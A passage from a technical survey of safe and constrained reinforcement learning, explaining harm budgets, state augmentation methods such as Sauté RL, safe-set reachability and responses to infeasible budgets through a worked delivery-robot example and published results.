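where μ is the probability of the rarest possible outcome, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of error. For the robot, with 11 states, three actions, μ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 224 trials. If the rarest accident had a probability of one in ten thousand, it would be about 112,000. An accident that never occurs in the trials can make k\* too low, and nothing in the computation would reveal the mistake.

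### The delivery robot with a hard budget

For the robot that may wait, k\* is 0 for waiting and 1 for a delivery at either speed. With a budget of one breakage, it may therefore deliver until something breaks, and must then wait. What remains is to choose its speed. Let W(m) be the best expected reward with m slots left and one breakage still allowed. Once the budget is gone the robot earns nothing more, so

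W(m) = max( 3 + 0.8 W(m − 1), 1 + 0.95 W(m − 1) ),

with the fast delivery on the left and the careful one on the right. Going fast is better as long as W(m − 1) is below 2/0.15, or about 13.3. With nine slots left W is about 12.99, so the robot goes fast throughout. It reaches its nth delivery with probability 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, and its expected reward is

3(1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8⁹) = 15(1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 13.4.

The threshold of 13.3 equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier under an average budget of 1.25, because both are the penalty for a breakage at which fast and careful deliveries are equally good. Here the penalty is the future earnings that a breakage would forfeit, which fall from 12.99 at the first delivery to zero at the last. With eleven slots, a breakage on the first delivery would forfeit 13.39, which is above the threshold, so the robot should make that delivery carefully.

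Larger budgets need no new method, because a run that starts with a smaller budget is simply a run that starts in a different state. One computation covers them all:

| Hard budget | Expected reward | Expected breakages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 13.4 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 22.8 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 1.84 |
| No limit | 30 | 2 |

### Sauté RL

Exact recursions need a list of states. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, bring the same idea to neural networks (the name stands for "safety augmented"). They give the policy one extra input, z, which starts at d and changes by

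zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ.

Dividing by the discount factor γ expresses the remaining budget in units of harm at the present step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts with a budget of 1.25 and does no harm for 100 steps has a z of about 3.4. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, so z was the budget minus the harm done.

Sootla and colleagues then change the reward so that the agent receives its normal reward while z is at least zero, but once z is negative it receives a penalty of n at every step instead. If n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected penalty would stay within the budget with probability 1. n must be finite to be used in computation, but they prove that the optimal values approach those of the strict problem as n grows.

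If the penalty n is finite, a violation can still be worth risking when it is unlikely enough. Suppose the robot has no budget left and a breakage would lead to one penalised step. A fast delivery is worth 3 − 0.2n and a careful one 1 − 0.05n, so the robot stops delivering only if n exceeds 20. If a careful delivery broke something once in 10,000 times, n would have to exceed 10,000. But Sootla and colleagues found that very large penalties can cause problems in training. On a simulated double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more outliers again. They attribute this to numerical trouble in training. The method is therefore least dependable for rare accidents, where an almost-sure limit differs most from a limit on the average.

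Because only the environment changes, the designer can keep any standard learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues combined the method with three algorithms on a task that required swinging a pendulum upright while avoiding a range of angles. None of the policies exceeded the budget in a test run, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some runs. With 100 test runs for each of five training runs, a violation rate of about 0.6% could still produce no violations.

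Only the starting position was random in the double pendulum task, yet costs varied widely under CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO. Both favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others, which kept the average cost within the limit. Sauté RL had the best overall results on this task. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the policy's inputs but kept the penalty, the policy used much less than its budget and did its task worse, much as the robot that cannot see its breakages makes only one delivery. Removing z did little harm on the single pendulum, where all runs started from nearly the same position and so had similar budgets left at any given time.

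A trained policy also works with budgets it was not trained on. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few runs that exceeded the budget. Drawing the budget at random between 5 and 100 during training improved compliance.

The method did less well in Safety Gym, where a few runs exceeded the budget and a few others earned little enough reward to lower the average. Sootla and colleagues handle only one budget, and each additional budget would add an input and require more data. Their method also does nothing to prevent violations during training, and it does not usefully rank policies when all of them must exceed the budget.

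### Raising the budget during training

Once the budget is an input, a designer can change it while the agent learns. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues start with a strict budget and raise it towards the real one, a method they call Simmer. They had noticed that agents trained on smaller budgets caused smaller bursts of harm early in training.

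One version of Simmer adjusts the budget with a controller like the PID rule for the Lagrange multiplier, but without the derivative term. It compares the measured cost with a schedule chosen in advance and moves the budget by a limited amount each round. The other version learns by trial and error whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. It receives a reward of 2 for lowering the budget when costs are well above it or raising it when costs are well below it. On the pendulum, neither version could prevent an initial burst of violations, but both then greatly reduced the number of training runs that broke an almost-sure limit. The controller did better, but it needed a sensible schedule from the designer.

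Sootla and colleagues also argue that a policy often needs to see its remaining budget when the limit is on average cost. In their example, a robot can take either of two safe paths through a hazardous area. The paths cross, and a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing goes over budget. This shows that memory matters on individual runs, but it does not overturn the classical result for averages. A robot that chose at random at the crossing would go over budget on some runs and under on others, and with the right odds its average reward and cost would match those of a robot that remembered its path.

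The measured benefit more likely comes from improved learning. A Lagrangian version of PPO had trouble converging on the pendulum task, and adding the remaining budget to its inputs almost eliminated violations of the average limit. Harm was rare in these tasks, and the extra input shows throughout a run how close the agent is to its limit. In Safety Gym, with the budget raised from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, Simmer with a PID multiplier earned about as much as the PID method alone and generally did less harm in training. Simmer needs more data because it learns a series of policies, and it has no proof of safety.

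### When harm comes in uneven amounts

The remaining budget is simple to track when it counts breakages, but repair bills can be of any size. McMahan and Zhu study this case under an anytime constraint, where the running total must never exceed the budget. They prove that the policy needs to know only the state, the step and the total so far, and that it does not need to randomise. If a randomised policy is certain to stay within the budget, every action it might take is safe, so the agent can always take the best of those actions. Randomising helps under an average limit because small bills in some runs can offset large ones in others. A limit on every run does not allow this.

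Their algorithm builds the list of possible totals forwards from the start. It begins with a total of zero and adds each new total that an action could produce, keeping only actions whose every possible cost fits within the budget. It then solves the enlarged problem backwards, with work proportional to

H S² A n D,

where H is the number of steps, n is the largest number of different costs one action can have, and D is the largest number of different totals possible at any step. If repair bills are in whole euros and the budget is 1,000 euros, D is at most 1,001. If bills can be any amount, D may double with every step, to about a thousand totals after ten steps and 10¹⁵ after fifty.

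The problem is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. At each step the agent takes or leaves an item, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. This encoding uses only one state, two actions and no randomness. The problem stays tractable when costs can be written with few digits, because D is then small.

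For other costs, McMahan and Zhu round the running total down to a multiple of some unit ℓ at each step. Rounding understates the total by at most ℓ per step, so over H steps the policy earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds the budget by at most Hℓ. In their knapsack experiments, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The rounded method took about two seconds for 100 steps when it was allowed to exceed the budget by 10%.

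A designer who cannot accept any overshoot can run the rounded method with the budget reduced by Hℓ. This guarantees only the best reward for the reduced budget, which may be far lower than the best reward for the full budget. The robot's reward, for example, drops to zero when its budget falls just below 1. On McMahan and Zhu's random knapsack problems, the two versions of the method earned similar rewards, so such drops may be uncommon when there are many small costs.

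### Work that never ends

An agent that works indefinitely has no fixed total to count down from, but it may have a limit on its average cost per step. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add to the state a running total z of how far costs have exceeded the permitted rate. The reward at each step becomes

r(s, a) + Φ(zₜ) − Φ(zₜ₊₁),

where Φ is zero when z is negative, rises as a quadratic up to z = W, and then rises in a straight line with slope Λ. Over a whole run the terms in Φ cancel except for the last, so the agent's total is its ordinary reward minus Φ of the final excess. Each further unit of excess costs little when z is small and at most Λ when it is large. Yu and colleagues set Λ to 2/ζ, where ζ is the margin of strict feasibility. This is twice the highest value the optimal multiplier could take when rewards lie between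 0 and 1.

This penalty is bounded, whereas Sauté RL's is infinite in theory. A bounded penalty makes the learning easier to analyse but gives a weaker guarantee. After T steps of learning, the total excess and the shortfall in reward are each at most about a constant times √T, with high probability. A run 100 times longer may therefore have ten times the total excess, even though the average excess per step is ten times smaller. The penalty also applies only once z becomes positive, so an agent that has long stayed below its limit can do a lot of harm before it is penalised.

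The proof assumes a finite number of states, known rewards and costs, and an environment in which the agent can always return to any state that matters in the long run. The last condition excludes Haviv's three chains and many kinds of irreversible harm. In a simulation of 32,000 steps, the method had less excess and a smaller reward shortfall than a recent primal-dual method.

### Adding the multiplier instead

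*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds the Lagrange multiplier λ to the state. During training, the policy learns the best response to each fixed value of λ. Once deployed, the agent keeps updating λ as a primal-dual method would, and the policy switches between behaviours without further learning.

In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the corridor between them. No fixed pair of multipliers singles out a policy that does this, but changing the multipliers over time can move the agent between the rooms in the right proportions. A primal-dual method that had to relearn its policy took roughly 8,000 rounds to change its behaviour after a multiplier crossed the critical value, whereas a policy that already takes the multipliers λ as an input changes at once.

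As long as λ stays above zero, it equals the accumulated excess times the step size, so it also records past harm. Unlike Yu and colleagues' z, λ cannot fall below zero, so the agent cannot save up unlimited credit for good behaviour. The policy also differs in ignoring how its actions will change λ. If some policy meets every limit with a margin, each run's long-run average costs meet their limits with probability 1. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met their requirements.

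This guarantee does not limit total harm, and λ is a poor substitute for the remaining budget when the limit is hard. As with Sauté RL's penalty, the robot waits only when λ is above 20. With a step size of 2, it would have to break more than ten things before it stopped. A much larger step size would stop it after one breakage, but the guaranteed reward falls in proportion to the step size. The robot would also start delivering again after a while, because the method requires a permitted rate of harm above zero, so λ falls while the robot waits and eventually drops below 20.

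## Can an agent avoid every situation from which the budget cannot be kept?

In control engineering, the standard way to keep a machine out of states where an accident is unavoidable is to work out in advance which states are safe and permit only actions that lead from one safe state to another. This works well for limits that apply at every moment, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. A harm budget is harder to keep this way because the set of safe states shrinks as the agent uses its budget, and bad luck can put the agent outside the set.

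### The largest safe set

Suppose the delivery robot must never come within one metre of a glass door at the end of a corridor. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one metre per step, and then it moves. At a speed of 4, it travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres before stopping, even if it brakes as hard as it can, so it must start braking at least 7 metres from the door. At the same speed but 5 metres from the door, it has not yet broken the rule, but no policy can prevent it from doing so.

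*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example of one car following another. A rule that checks only for a collision at the next step permits speeds at which the following car cannot brake in time. The tutorial proves that the largest safe set contains exactly the states from which some policy satisfies the limit at every future step. For the robot, these are the states at least 1 + v(v − 1)/2 metres from the door, where v is its speed.

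Reachability analysis finds this set by computing a number for every state. Let h(s) be at most zero when state s satisfies the limit. For the robot, h can be one minus its distance from the door. The number is

V_h\*(s) = min_π maxₜ h(sₜ),

which is the value of h at the worst moment of the best available run. At a speed of 4 and a distance of 10 metres, hard braking leaves the robot 4 metres from the door, so the number is −3. At 6 metres it is 1. The safe set contains the states where V_h\* is at most zero, and a robot that starts there always has an action that keeps it there.

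How to find the whole set in a large problem is still an open question, according to *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Neural networks can approximate the set, but often without formal guarantees, and methods that verify the networks are also hard to scale to large problems.

### Enlarging the part of the set that is known

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from any policy and improve its safety and its reward together. They use a feasibility function, which is zero in states from which the current policy stays safe for ever and positive elsewhere. One choice is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps before the first violation. Each round has three steps:

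1. Compute the reward that the current policy earns from each state.
2. Compute the feasibility function, which marks out the current policy's safe region.
3. Update the policy. Outside the region, choose the action that lowers the feasibility function most. Inside it, choose the most rewarding action that keeps the agent in the region.

Suppose the robot's first policy is never to change speed. The policy's safe region then contains only the states where the robot is standing still. Outside that region, braking delays the violation for at least as long as any other action, so the updated policy brakes whenever the robot is moving, assuming it chooses braking when braking and coasting tie. This new policy is safe from every state in the largest safe set. In the next round, the robot can start to pursue reward, picking up speed as long as it could still stop in time.

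Yang and colleagues prove that, in an environment with finitely many states and no randomness, the region never shrinks, the reward inside it never falls, and both converge to the best possible. By contrast, CPO's recovery step ignores reward until the policy is back within its limit. In experiments, their method had no violations on small tasks, and fewer violations and better rewards than existing methods on larger ones.

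### Why one set is not enough for a budget

Yang and colleagues point out that the discounted number of violations also works as a feasibility function, because it is zero exactly when the policy never violates the limit. Replacing zero with a positive threshold might therefore be a way to handle a budget.

Discounting is one obstacle, because a future violation counts for more as it gets closer. With γ = 0.9, a single violation counts as 0.81 when it is two steps ahead and 0.9 when it is one step ahead. If the threshold is 0.85, the agent leaves the set of states from which the budget can be kept after one step, even though it has done no harm yet and everything has gone according to plan.

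A fixed threshold also doesn't account for past harm. In Castellano and colleagues' left-or-right problem, going left does one unit of damage and going right ends the run. The agent can always keep future damage within one unit by going right, however many times it has already gone left. A budget of zero avoids both difficulties because nonnegative costs can total zero only if each is zero. For any larger budget, the safe set has to change as the agent uses the budget.

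### Removing the actions a budget cannot cover

Brahmanage and Kumar use the feasible sets for each remaining budget, described earlier, to train a policy from recorded data. Training from recorded data is called offline reinforcement learning, and it suits tasks such as steering large ships, where trial and error would be too dangerous. Their method has three steps.

The first step ignores reward and estimates the least future cost V_C\* and the action costs Q_C\*. Estimates for actions missing from the recordings could be badly wrong, so the learner evaluates only recorded actions. It penalises estimates of V_C\* more for being too high than for being too low, which moves them from the average cost in the data towards the lowest.

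In the second step, the learner assigns each recorded action a random budget δ between Q_C\*(s, a) and the largest possible total cost, so every action in the new data fits its budget. The learner can use every recording, because a large enough budget always exists.

The third step trains an ordinary offline algorithm to maximise reward, with the budget as an extra input. It needs no Lagrange multiplier, because the cost estimates do not depend on the policy being trained. The finished policy accepts any budget, as Sauté RL's does, but training it requires no new runs in the environment.

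The theory covers policies that never take an action whose Q_C\* exceeds the budget, but in practice nothing blocks such actions. The method relies on the fact that offline algorithms tend to stay close to the actions in their data. Brahmanage and Kumar found that the method needed no further penalty.

### A budget that leaves out luck

The method also needs a rule for updating the budget after each step. Subtracting the actual harm does not work when outcomes are random. For example, if the delivery robot breaks something on a careful first delivery, neither speed fits within the remaining budget, and no choice of action could have ruled this out.

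Brahmanage and Kumar instead use the update

δ′ = V_C\*(s′) + (δ − Q_C\*(s, a))/γ.

The first term is the least future cost of the next state, whatever that state turns out to be. The second is the part of the old budget that the action did not need. It cannot be negative if the action fitted the budget. So δ′ is never less than V_C\*(s′), the slack stays at zero or above, and at least one action always fits the new budget.

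The rule also keeps the expected total within the budget. By definition, Q_C\*(s, a) is the cost c of the step plus γ times the average of V_C\*(s′). Averaging the update over the possible next states therefore gives

c + γ E[δ′] = Q_C\*(s, a) + δ − Q_C\*(s, a) = δ.

The cost of each step plus the discounted average of the next budget equals the current budget. Applying this rule at every step shows that the expected total cost is at most the initial budget. If nothing is random, the rule reduces to subtracting the actual cost.

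To see what happens when the next state depends on luck, suppose the robot has 1.25 of its budget left and seven deliveries to make. It takes a lift that stops at the wrong floor one time in ten, and the wrong floor is full of glass. The ride itself breaks nothing. Without discounting, the figures are:

| | Right floor | Wrong floor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Least future cost | 0.35 | 1.4 |
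| Budget after subtracting actual harm | 1.25 | 1.25 (infeasible) |
| Budget under the new rule | 1.145 | 2.195 |

The least future cost averages 0.455, which leaves slack of 0.795 on either floor. The new budget averages 1.25, but it rises to 2.195 when the lift goes wrong. This budget is the amount of future harm the agent may risk, not the amount left of the original budget.

The starting budget follows the same principle. If the robot has ten deliveries on half of its days and four on the others, its least future cost is 0.5 on the ten-delivery days and 0.2 on the four-delivery days. An average budget of 0.4 then becomes 0.55 on the longer days and 0.25 on the shorter ones, which leaves slack of 0.05 on both.

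On an ordinary day with ten deliveries and a budget of 1.25, the rule allows five fast deliveries no matter what breaks. A robot that has broken something on each of its first four fast deliveries may still make a fifth. The guarantee holds only on average, so a single day can exceed the budget.

### Feasible policies the method leaves out

Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that in a random environment their rule may exclude some policies that meet the expected budget. The delivery robot example shows two ways this can happen.

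With a budget of 1.3, the best policy sometimes makes a sixth fast delivery. Under the new rule, every action the policy might take must fit within the remaining slack by itself. A sixth fast delivery needs slack of 0.15, but only 0.05 is left, so the robot makes only five fast deliveries and earns 20 instead of about 20.67.

The rule also gives the agent the same slack after good and bad luck, even when taking risks earns more in one case. Suppose a fast delivery earns 5 instead of 3 on a randomly chosen half of the days. With an average budget of 1.25, the best plan is to make all ten deliveries fast on the higher-paying days and carefully on the others, for an average reward of 30. The rule allows five fast deliveries every day, for an average reward of 25.

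In Brahmanage and Kumar's grid world, the loss of reward was small and disappeared as the environment became less noisy.

Several budgets at once are harder to handle. Brahmanage and Kumar propose tracking each budget separately and keeping only actions that fit all of them. But with the earlier limits of 1.1 breakages and 90 minutes, the robot can make four fast and five careful deliveries, after which a fast tenth delivery would exceed the breakage budget and a careful one would exceed the time budget. Checking each budget separately does not reveal this conflict until the last delivery.

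### Results on recorded data

Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on 38 simulated tasks from a standard benchmark for offline safe learning. They compared it with four methods that also accept different budgets. The table lists average cost, then average reward. Costs are multiples of the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation.

| Suite | New method | Highest-earning rival | Highest-earning rival within the limit |
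|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, 21 tasks | 0.57 / 0.38 | 1.06 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.36 |
| Bullet Safety Gym, 8 tasks | 0.67 / 0.58 | 1.04 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.57 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.81 / 0.69 | 1.24 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.42 |

The new method's average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks, and none of the competing methods achieved this. Its reward was about 30% lower than that of the competing method with the highest reward in Safety Gym, 15% lower in Bullet Safety Gym and 7% lower in MetaDrive.

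These are averages over runs, random seeds and three budgets. On one Safety Gym task, the mean cost was 0.79 with a reported spread of 2.10. Since costs are never negative, a spread that large means some results were far over the limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar also ran a version that subtracts actual costs, and it too stayed within the limit on average on every task. The update rule made only a modest difference in Safety Gym, where subtraction had an average cost of 0.65 and a reward of 0.36, against 0.57 and 0.38 for the luck-free rule. In MetaDrive, which is deterministic, subtraction earned much more reward (0.69 against 0.48), so the main results for that suite use it.

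The results also depended on a parameter in the first step that controls how far the estimate leans towards low costs. On a task with a rolling ball, changing this parameter from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the average cost from 0.07 to 3.09 times the limit. A designer who cannot test policies before using them would struggle to find the right value.

### Steering ships through the Singapore Strait

For a more realistic test, Brahmanage and Kumar used about two years of position reports from tankers and cargo vessels in the Singapore Strait. In a simulator, the policy steered one ship while the others repeated their historical routes. The policy received a reward when its ship reached its goal and a cost of 1 for each step the ship spent within 555 metres of another vessel. The test used the most congested fifth of the scenarios.

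| | Reached the goal | Share of time close to another ship | Average distance from the human route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 100% | 30% | 0 m |
| New method | 88% | 26% | 52 m |
| Policy switching | 73% | 23% | 87 m |
| Latent-space policy | 23% | 17% | 252 m |
| Budget-conditioned actor-critic | 0% | 11% | 371 m |

The new method reached the goal most often but also spent more time near other ships than the other methods. They stayed clear of ships partly by abandoning the task. The actor-critic method, for example, never reached the goal and travelled at an average of 21 metres per second, compared with about 4 for the human crews. The comparison with policy switching is closer. The new method reached the goal 15 percentage points more often and spent 3 percentage points more of its time near other ships. The other ships did not react, so the simulation cannot show whether a real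 crew would have had to turn away.

### A limit on every continuation

An agent can meet a limit on its expected total by doing little harm early and a great deal later, or by averaging bad runs with good ones. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, rule out both by limiting the future cost after every history that has a positive chance of occurring. If h is such a history and s is its last state, the policy π must satisfy

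V_c^π(h) ≤ θ(s),

where V_c^π(h) is the expected discounted cost from that point onward and θ(s) is a limit that the designer sets for each state. One of their examples is a robot that enters a narrow passage near people. Its risk of collision should be acceptable from there on, and a low average risk at the time of deployment does not ensure that.

Applying the limit to every continuation prevents a policy from meeting a discounted budget merely by delaying harm. With γ = 0.99, a robot that breaks something on every delivery after its 500th can meet a budget of 1 when harm is counted from the start. Counted from delivery 501, its discounted total is 100, which violates the limit.

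Such a limit also bounds the undiscounted total over a fixed time. The expected cost of a step is the expected future cost before it minus γ times the expected future cost after it. If costs are never negative and θ is the same in every state, adding this up over T steps gives a total of at most

θ + (1 − γ)θ(T − 1).

With θ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the expected harm over a thousand steps is at most about 11. The bound grows without limit as the number of steps increases, so an agent that never stops can still do unlimited harm, but it cannot postpone the harm.

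The extra limits do not remove the oddity in Haviv's example. If the limit is 0.125 in states x and y and 0.2 in chain 1, action b satisfies the limit at y but breaks the limit at x, so the agent still cannot choose it.

### Why the agent may need its memory

Under an ordinary limit on expected cost, a policy gains no advantage from remembering the past. Gan and Mandal use a three-state example to show that memory can help when every continuation has a limit. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, then moves to state 3. In state 3, action a has reward 0 and cost 0, while action b has reward 1 and cost 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from state 1 and 1 from states 2 and 3.

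A policy that depends only on the current state must use the same action probabilities in state 3 regardless of where the run began. Any chance of action b would break the limit for runs that began in state 1, so the policy always chooses a and earns nothing. A policy that also depends on the starting state can choose b after state 2 and a after state 1, which satisfies every limit and earns γ/2 on average.

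Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard, even if one accepts a slightly lower reward and slight violations. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each variable becomes a state with two actions. A memoryless policy has to make the same choice in that state for every condition, just as a solution to the puzzle must give the variable one value. An agent with memory can choose differently depending on which condition it came from, so it doesn't have to solve the puzzle.

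### Value-set iteration

Using memory also makes policies harder to compute, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Gan and Mandal avoid listing the histories by computing, for each state, the set of all pairs of expected reward and expected cost that a feasible policy can achieve from there.

Their algorithm, value-set iteration, starts with a square that contains every conceivable pair. In each round, it removes a pair from a state's set if the cost exceeds that state's limit, or if no mixture of actions can produce the pair from the pairs that remain for the next states. The sets shrink towards the correct ones. Starting with sets that are too large matters because empty sets also satisfy the equations, so an algorithm that started with empty sets would keep them empty.

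The agent's first target is the pair with the highest reward in the starting state's set. At each step, the agent works out a mixture of actions and a new target for every possible next state. In the three-state example, the target on reaching state 3 is a reward and cost of 1 if the agent came from state 2, and a reward and cost of 0 if it came from state 1. The agent has to remember only its current target.

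An exact description of the sets can become very large, so a practical version rounds them to a grid. For a fixed discount factor, this version finds in polynomial time a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and which exceeds each limit by at most δ (here an allowed error, not a budget). If the starting state's set becomes empty, no policy can satisfy all the limits exactly.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. The grid spacing is (1 − γ) times the smaller of ε and δ/2. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this gives about 40 billion grid points for each state, and the number grows exponentially with the number of costs. Gan and Mandal's program searches for the corners of each set instead of checking every point, and their demonstration has 4 states and 5 actions. The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities as input.

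### What the two guarantees promise

The robot's lift shows how the two approaches differ. Brahmanage and Kumar's rule lets the robot take the lift because the average least future cost of 0.455 is within its budget of 1.25. If the robot arrives at the wrong floor, the rule raises the budget to 2.195, so some action always fits. The robot avoids infeasible situations only in the sense that its budget adjusts to whatever has happened.

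Gan and Mandal's constraint applies the same limit of 1.25 to every continuation. Seven careful deliveries on the wrong floor would break 1.4 things on average, which exceeds the limit, so the constraint forbids the lift even if it goes wrong only once in a million rides. The robot has to take the stairs. If there are no stairs and it cannot refuse the deliveries, no policy is feasible. A designer who wants to permit the lift must set a higher limit for the wrong floor in advance.

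Neither guarantee depends on past harm. If the robot has broken three things before it reaches the right floor, the first rule allows the same slack as if it had broken none, and the second still permits up to 1.25 further breakages on average. An anytime constraint would have stopped the robot before it could risk a second breakage.

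## What should an agent do when no policy fits the remaining budget?

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a budget of 1.25 and breaks something on its fourth delivery. It has 0.25 left, but the other six deliveries carry an expected harm of at least 0.30, so every policy that makes all six is at least 0.05 over budget. A CMDP compares rewards only among feasible policies, so it doesn't determine what the robot should do here, and the designer has to decide that in advance.

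The robot could stop, follow the least-cost policy, relax the limit at a stated price, rank safety strictly above reward, or ask a person to raise the budget. These are the results over the last six deliveries:

| Response | Expected reward | Expected breakages |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all six deliveries | 0 | 0 |
| Make five carefully and refuse one | 5 | 0.25 |
| Follow the least-cost policy (six careful deliveries) | 6 | 0.30 |
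| Relax the limit by x at a price of 50x² | 7.1 | 0.38 |
| Rank safety first, checking again before each delivery | 8.9 | 0.52 |
| Ask a person, who raises the remaining budget to 0.60 | 10 | 0.60 |

The first two rows assume that refusing a delivery does no harm. In that case the robot needs to refuse only one delivery to meet a limit on the average. If the limit applied to every run, it would have to refuse all six, because any delivery might cause a second breakage.

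### Reducing harm and ignoring reward

The least-cost policy exceeds the budget by as little as possible. CPO's recovery step moves towards such a policy during training. Achiam and colleagues added the step because estimation errors can produce a policy from which no small update meets the limit. It changes the policy's parameters from θ to

θ − √(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b,

where b is the gradient of the expected cost, H measures how sharply the action probabilities respond to θ, and δ is the size of the trust region. Reward does not appear in the formula. The update takes the direction that lowers predicted cost most for a given change in behaviour, and goes as far as the trust region allows. A line search then checks the step against the sampled runs.

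Suppose the designer trains the robot on runs that start with a budget of 0.25 and six deliveries to make. The policy has one parameter, p, the probability of a fast delivery. Each recovery step lowers p by √(2δp(1 − p)). With δ = 0.01, the first step takes p from 0.50 to 0.43, and p reaches zero on the tenth. The robot then makes every delivery carefully and is still 0.05 over budget. Recovery steps happen only between rounds of training, so a deployed robot that has just broken something does not take one.

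Later algorithms are designed to give up less reward during recovery. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds the reward gradient to the step. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) gives up reward only if it finds no way to reduce harm without doing so. *CSPO* (2026) scales each correction by the steepness of the cost function, so that the policy does not overshoot the limit and lose reward needlessly. These methods help when the agent can avoid some harm with little loss of reward. The robot has no such option, because it loses 2 units of reward whenever it replaces a fast delivery with a careful one.

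### Ranking safety above reward

Under a strict ranking, the agent first minimises its expected excess over the budget and uses reward only to break ties. The robot would again make six careful deliveries. But if two careful routes were equally safe and one earned a tip, the robot would take that one, whereas under a rule that ignores reward it could take either.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* ranks its training updates in a similar way. It limits both the mean cost and a tail measure that combines the mean with the standard deviation. If no nearby policy meets the mean limit, the update only reduces the mean. If some nearby policy meets the mean limit but none meets both limits, the update reduces the tail measure while keeping the mean within its limit. The algorithm pursues reward only when a nearby policy meets both limits. None of these updates guarantees that the final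 policy meets the tail limit. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another method, RESPO, which can prioritise among several hard and soft constraints. Its developers used it to steer drones through a tunnel.

A ranking can still allow much more harm than the budget if the agent applies it afresh at every step. Suppose the robot goes fast whenever a fast delivery fits its remaining budget. After four careful deliveries without a breakage, it still has 0.25 left and two deliveries to make, so it makes the fifth fast. If nothing breaks, it makes the sixth fast too. Over the six deliveries it breaks 0.52 things on average, more than twice the 0.25 it had left at the start, because it uses the budget left over from good luck to go fast but cannot make up for bad luck. To keep the average at 0.30, the robot must commit at the start to making all six deliveries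 carefully.

### Paying to relax the limit

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose the limit along with the policy. The designer supplies a price h(x), in units of reward, for raising the budget by x. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) − h(x)  subject to  J_C(π) ≤ d + x.

The price is zero at x = 0 and rises at least as steeply with each further increase. Raising the budget slightly adds λ\* to the best reward for each unit of harm allowed, so it is worth doing until

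h′(x) = λ\*(d + x),

where h′(x) is the price of a little more relaxation and λ\*(d + x) is the optimal multiplier at the relaxed budget. Ding and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium, an idea they take from *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which relaxes requirements in other kinds of machine learning. They prove that an equilibrium exists, and that there is only one if h is strictly convex.

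With six deliveries left, the robot's multiplier is 13.3 for any remaining budget between 0.30 and 1.20. If the price is αx², the equilibrium is at x = 13.3/(2α), provided this is at least the 0.05 that the robot needs:

| α | Relaxation x | Expected fast deliveries | Expected breakages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.9 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |

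If the penalty for relaxing the budget is low, the robot thus relaxes it by several times the shortage of 0.05. To keep the relaxation as small as possible, the designer needs to set α above about 133. A linear penalty would act like a fixed penalty per unit, and the robot would make all six deliveries fast if it were below 13.3.

Unlike an ordinary CMDP, resilient reinforcement learning requires the designer to weigh harm against reward, but only harm beyond the original budget. The multiplier no longer diverges, because the budget can always be relaxed enough that some policy's harm falls strictly below it.

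The algorithm adds one update to the primal-dual loop. This update raises x when λ is above h′(x) and lowers x when λ is below it. After T rounds, the average shortfall in the objective and the average violation of the relaxed limits are at most proportional to 1/√T. Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy of a second version, which uses optimistic gradients, converges under stronger assumptions, including that h is strongly convex.

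Three simulations tested the resilient method in its basic and optimistic versions. The first used a randomly generated problem with 20 states and 5 actions. A higher penalty for relaxing requirements led to less relaxation, as the theory predicts. The optimistic version's policies converged at all three penalties tested, but the basic version's did not converge at the lowest. The second simulation used the earlier task with two rooms and a corridor, but started with infeasible requirements. Both versions relaxed one requirement more than the other. The third was a larger monitoring task that also started with infeasible requirements. Under a method that could not relax them, the agent never visited the area where it could earn reward, while under the resilient method it divided its time among all three areas.

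Relaxation is more useful when limits conflict. The earlier limits of 1.1 breakages and 90 minutes become compatible if the company raises the first by x breakages and the second by y minutes, with 40x + y ≥ 6. The company can allow 0.15 more breakages, six more minutes, or a mixture, depending on the penalties for relaxing each limit. Ding and colleagues simulate requirements of this kind, where missing a target is disappointing but doesn't injure anyone. They leave versions that learn from samples or use neural networks to future work.

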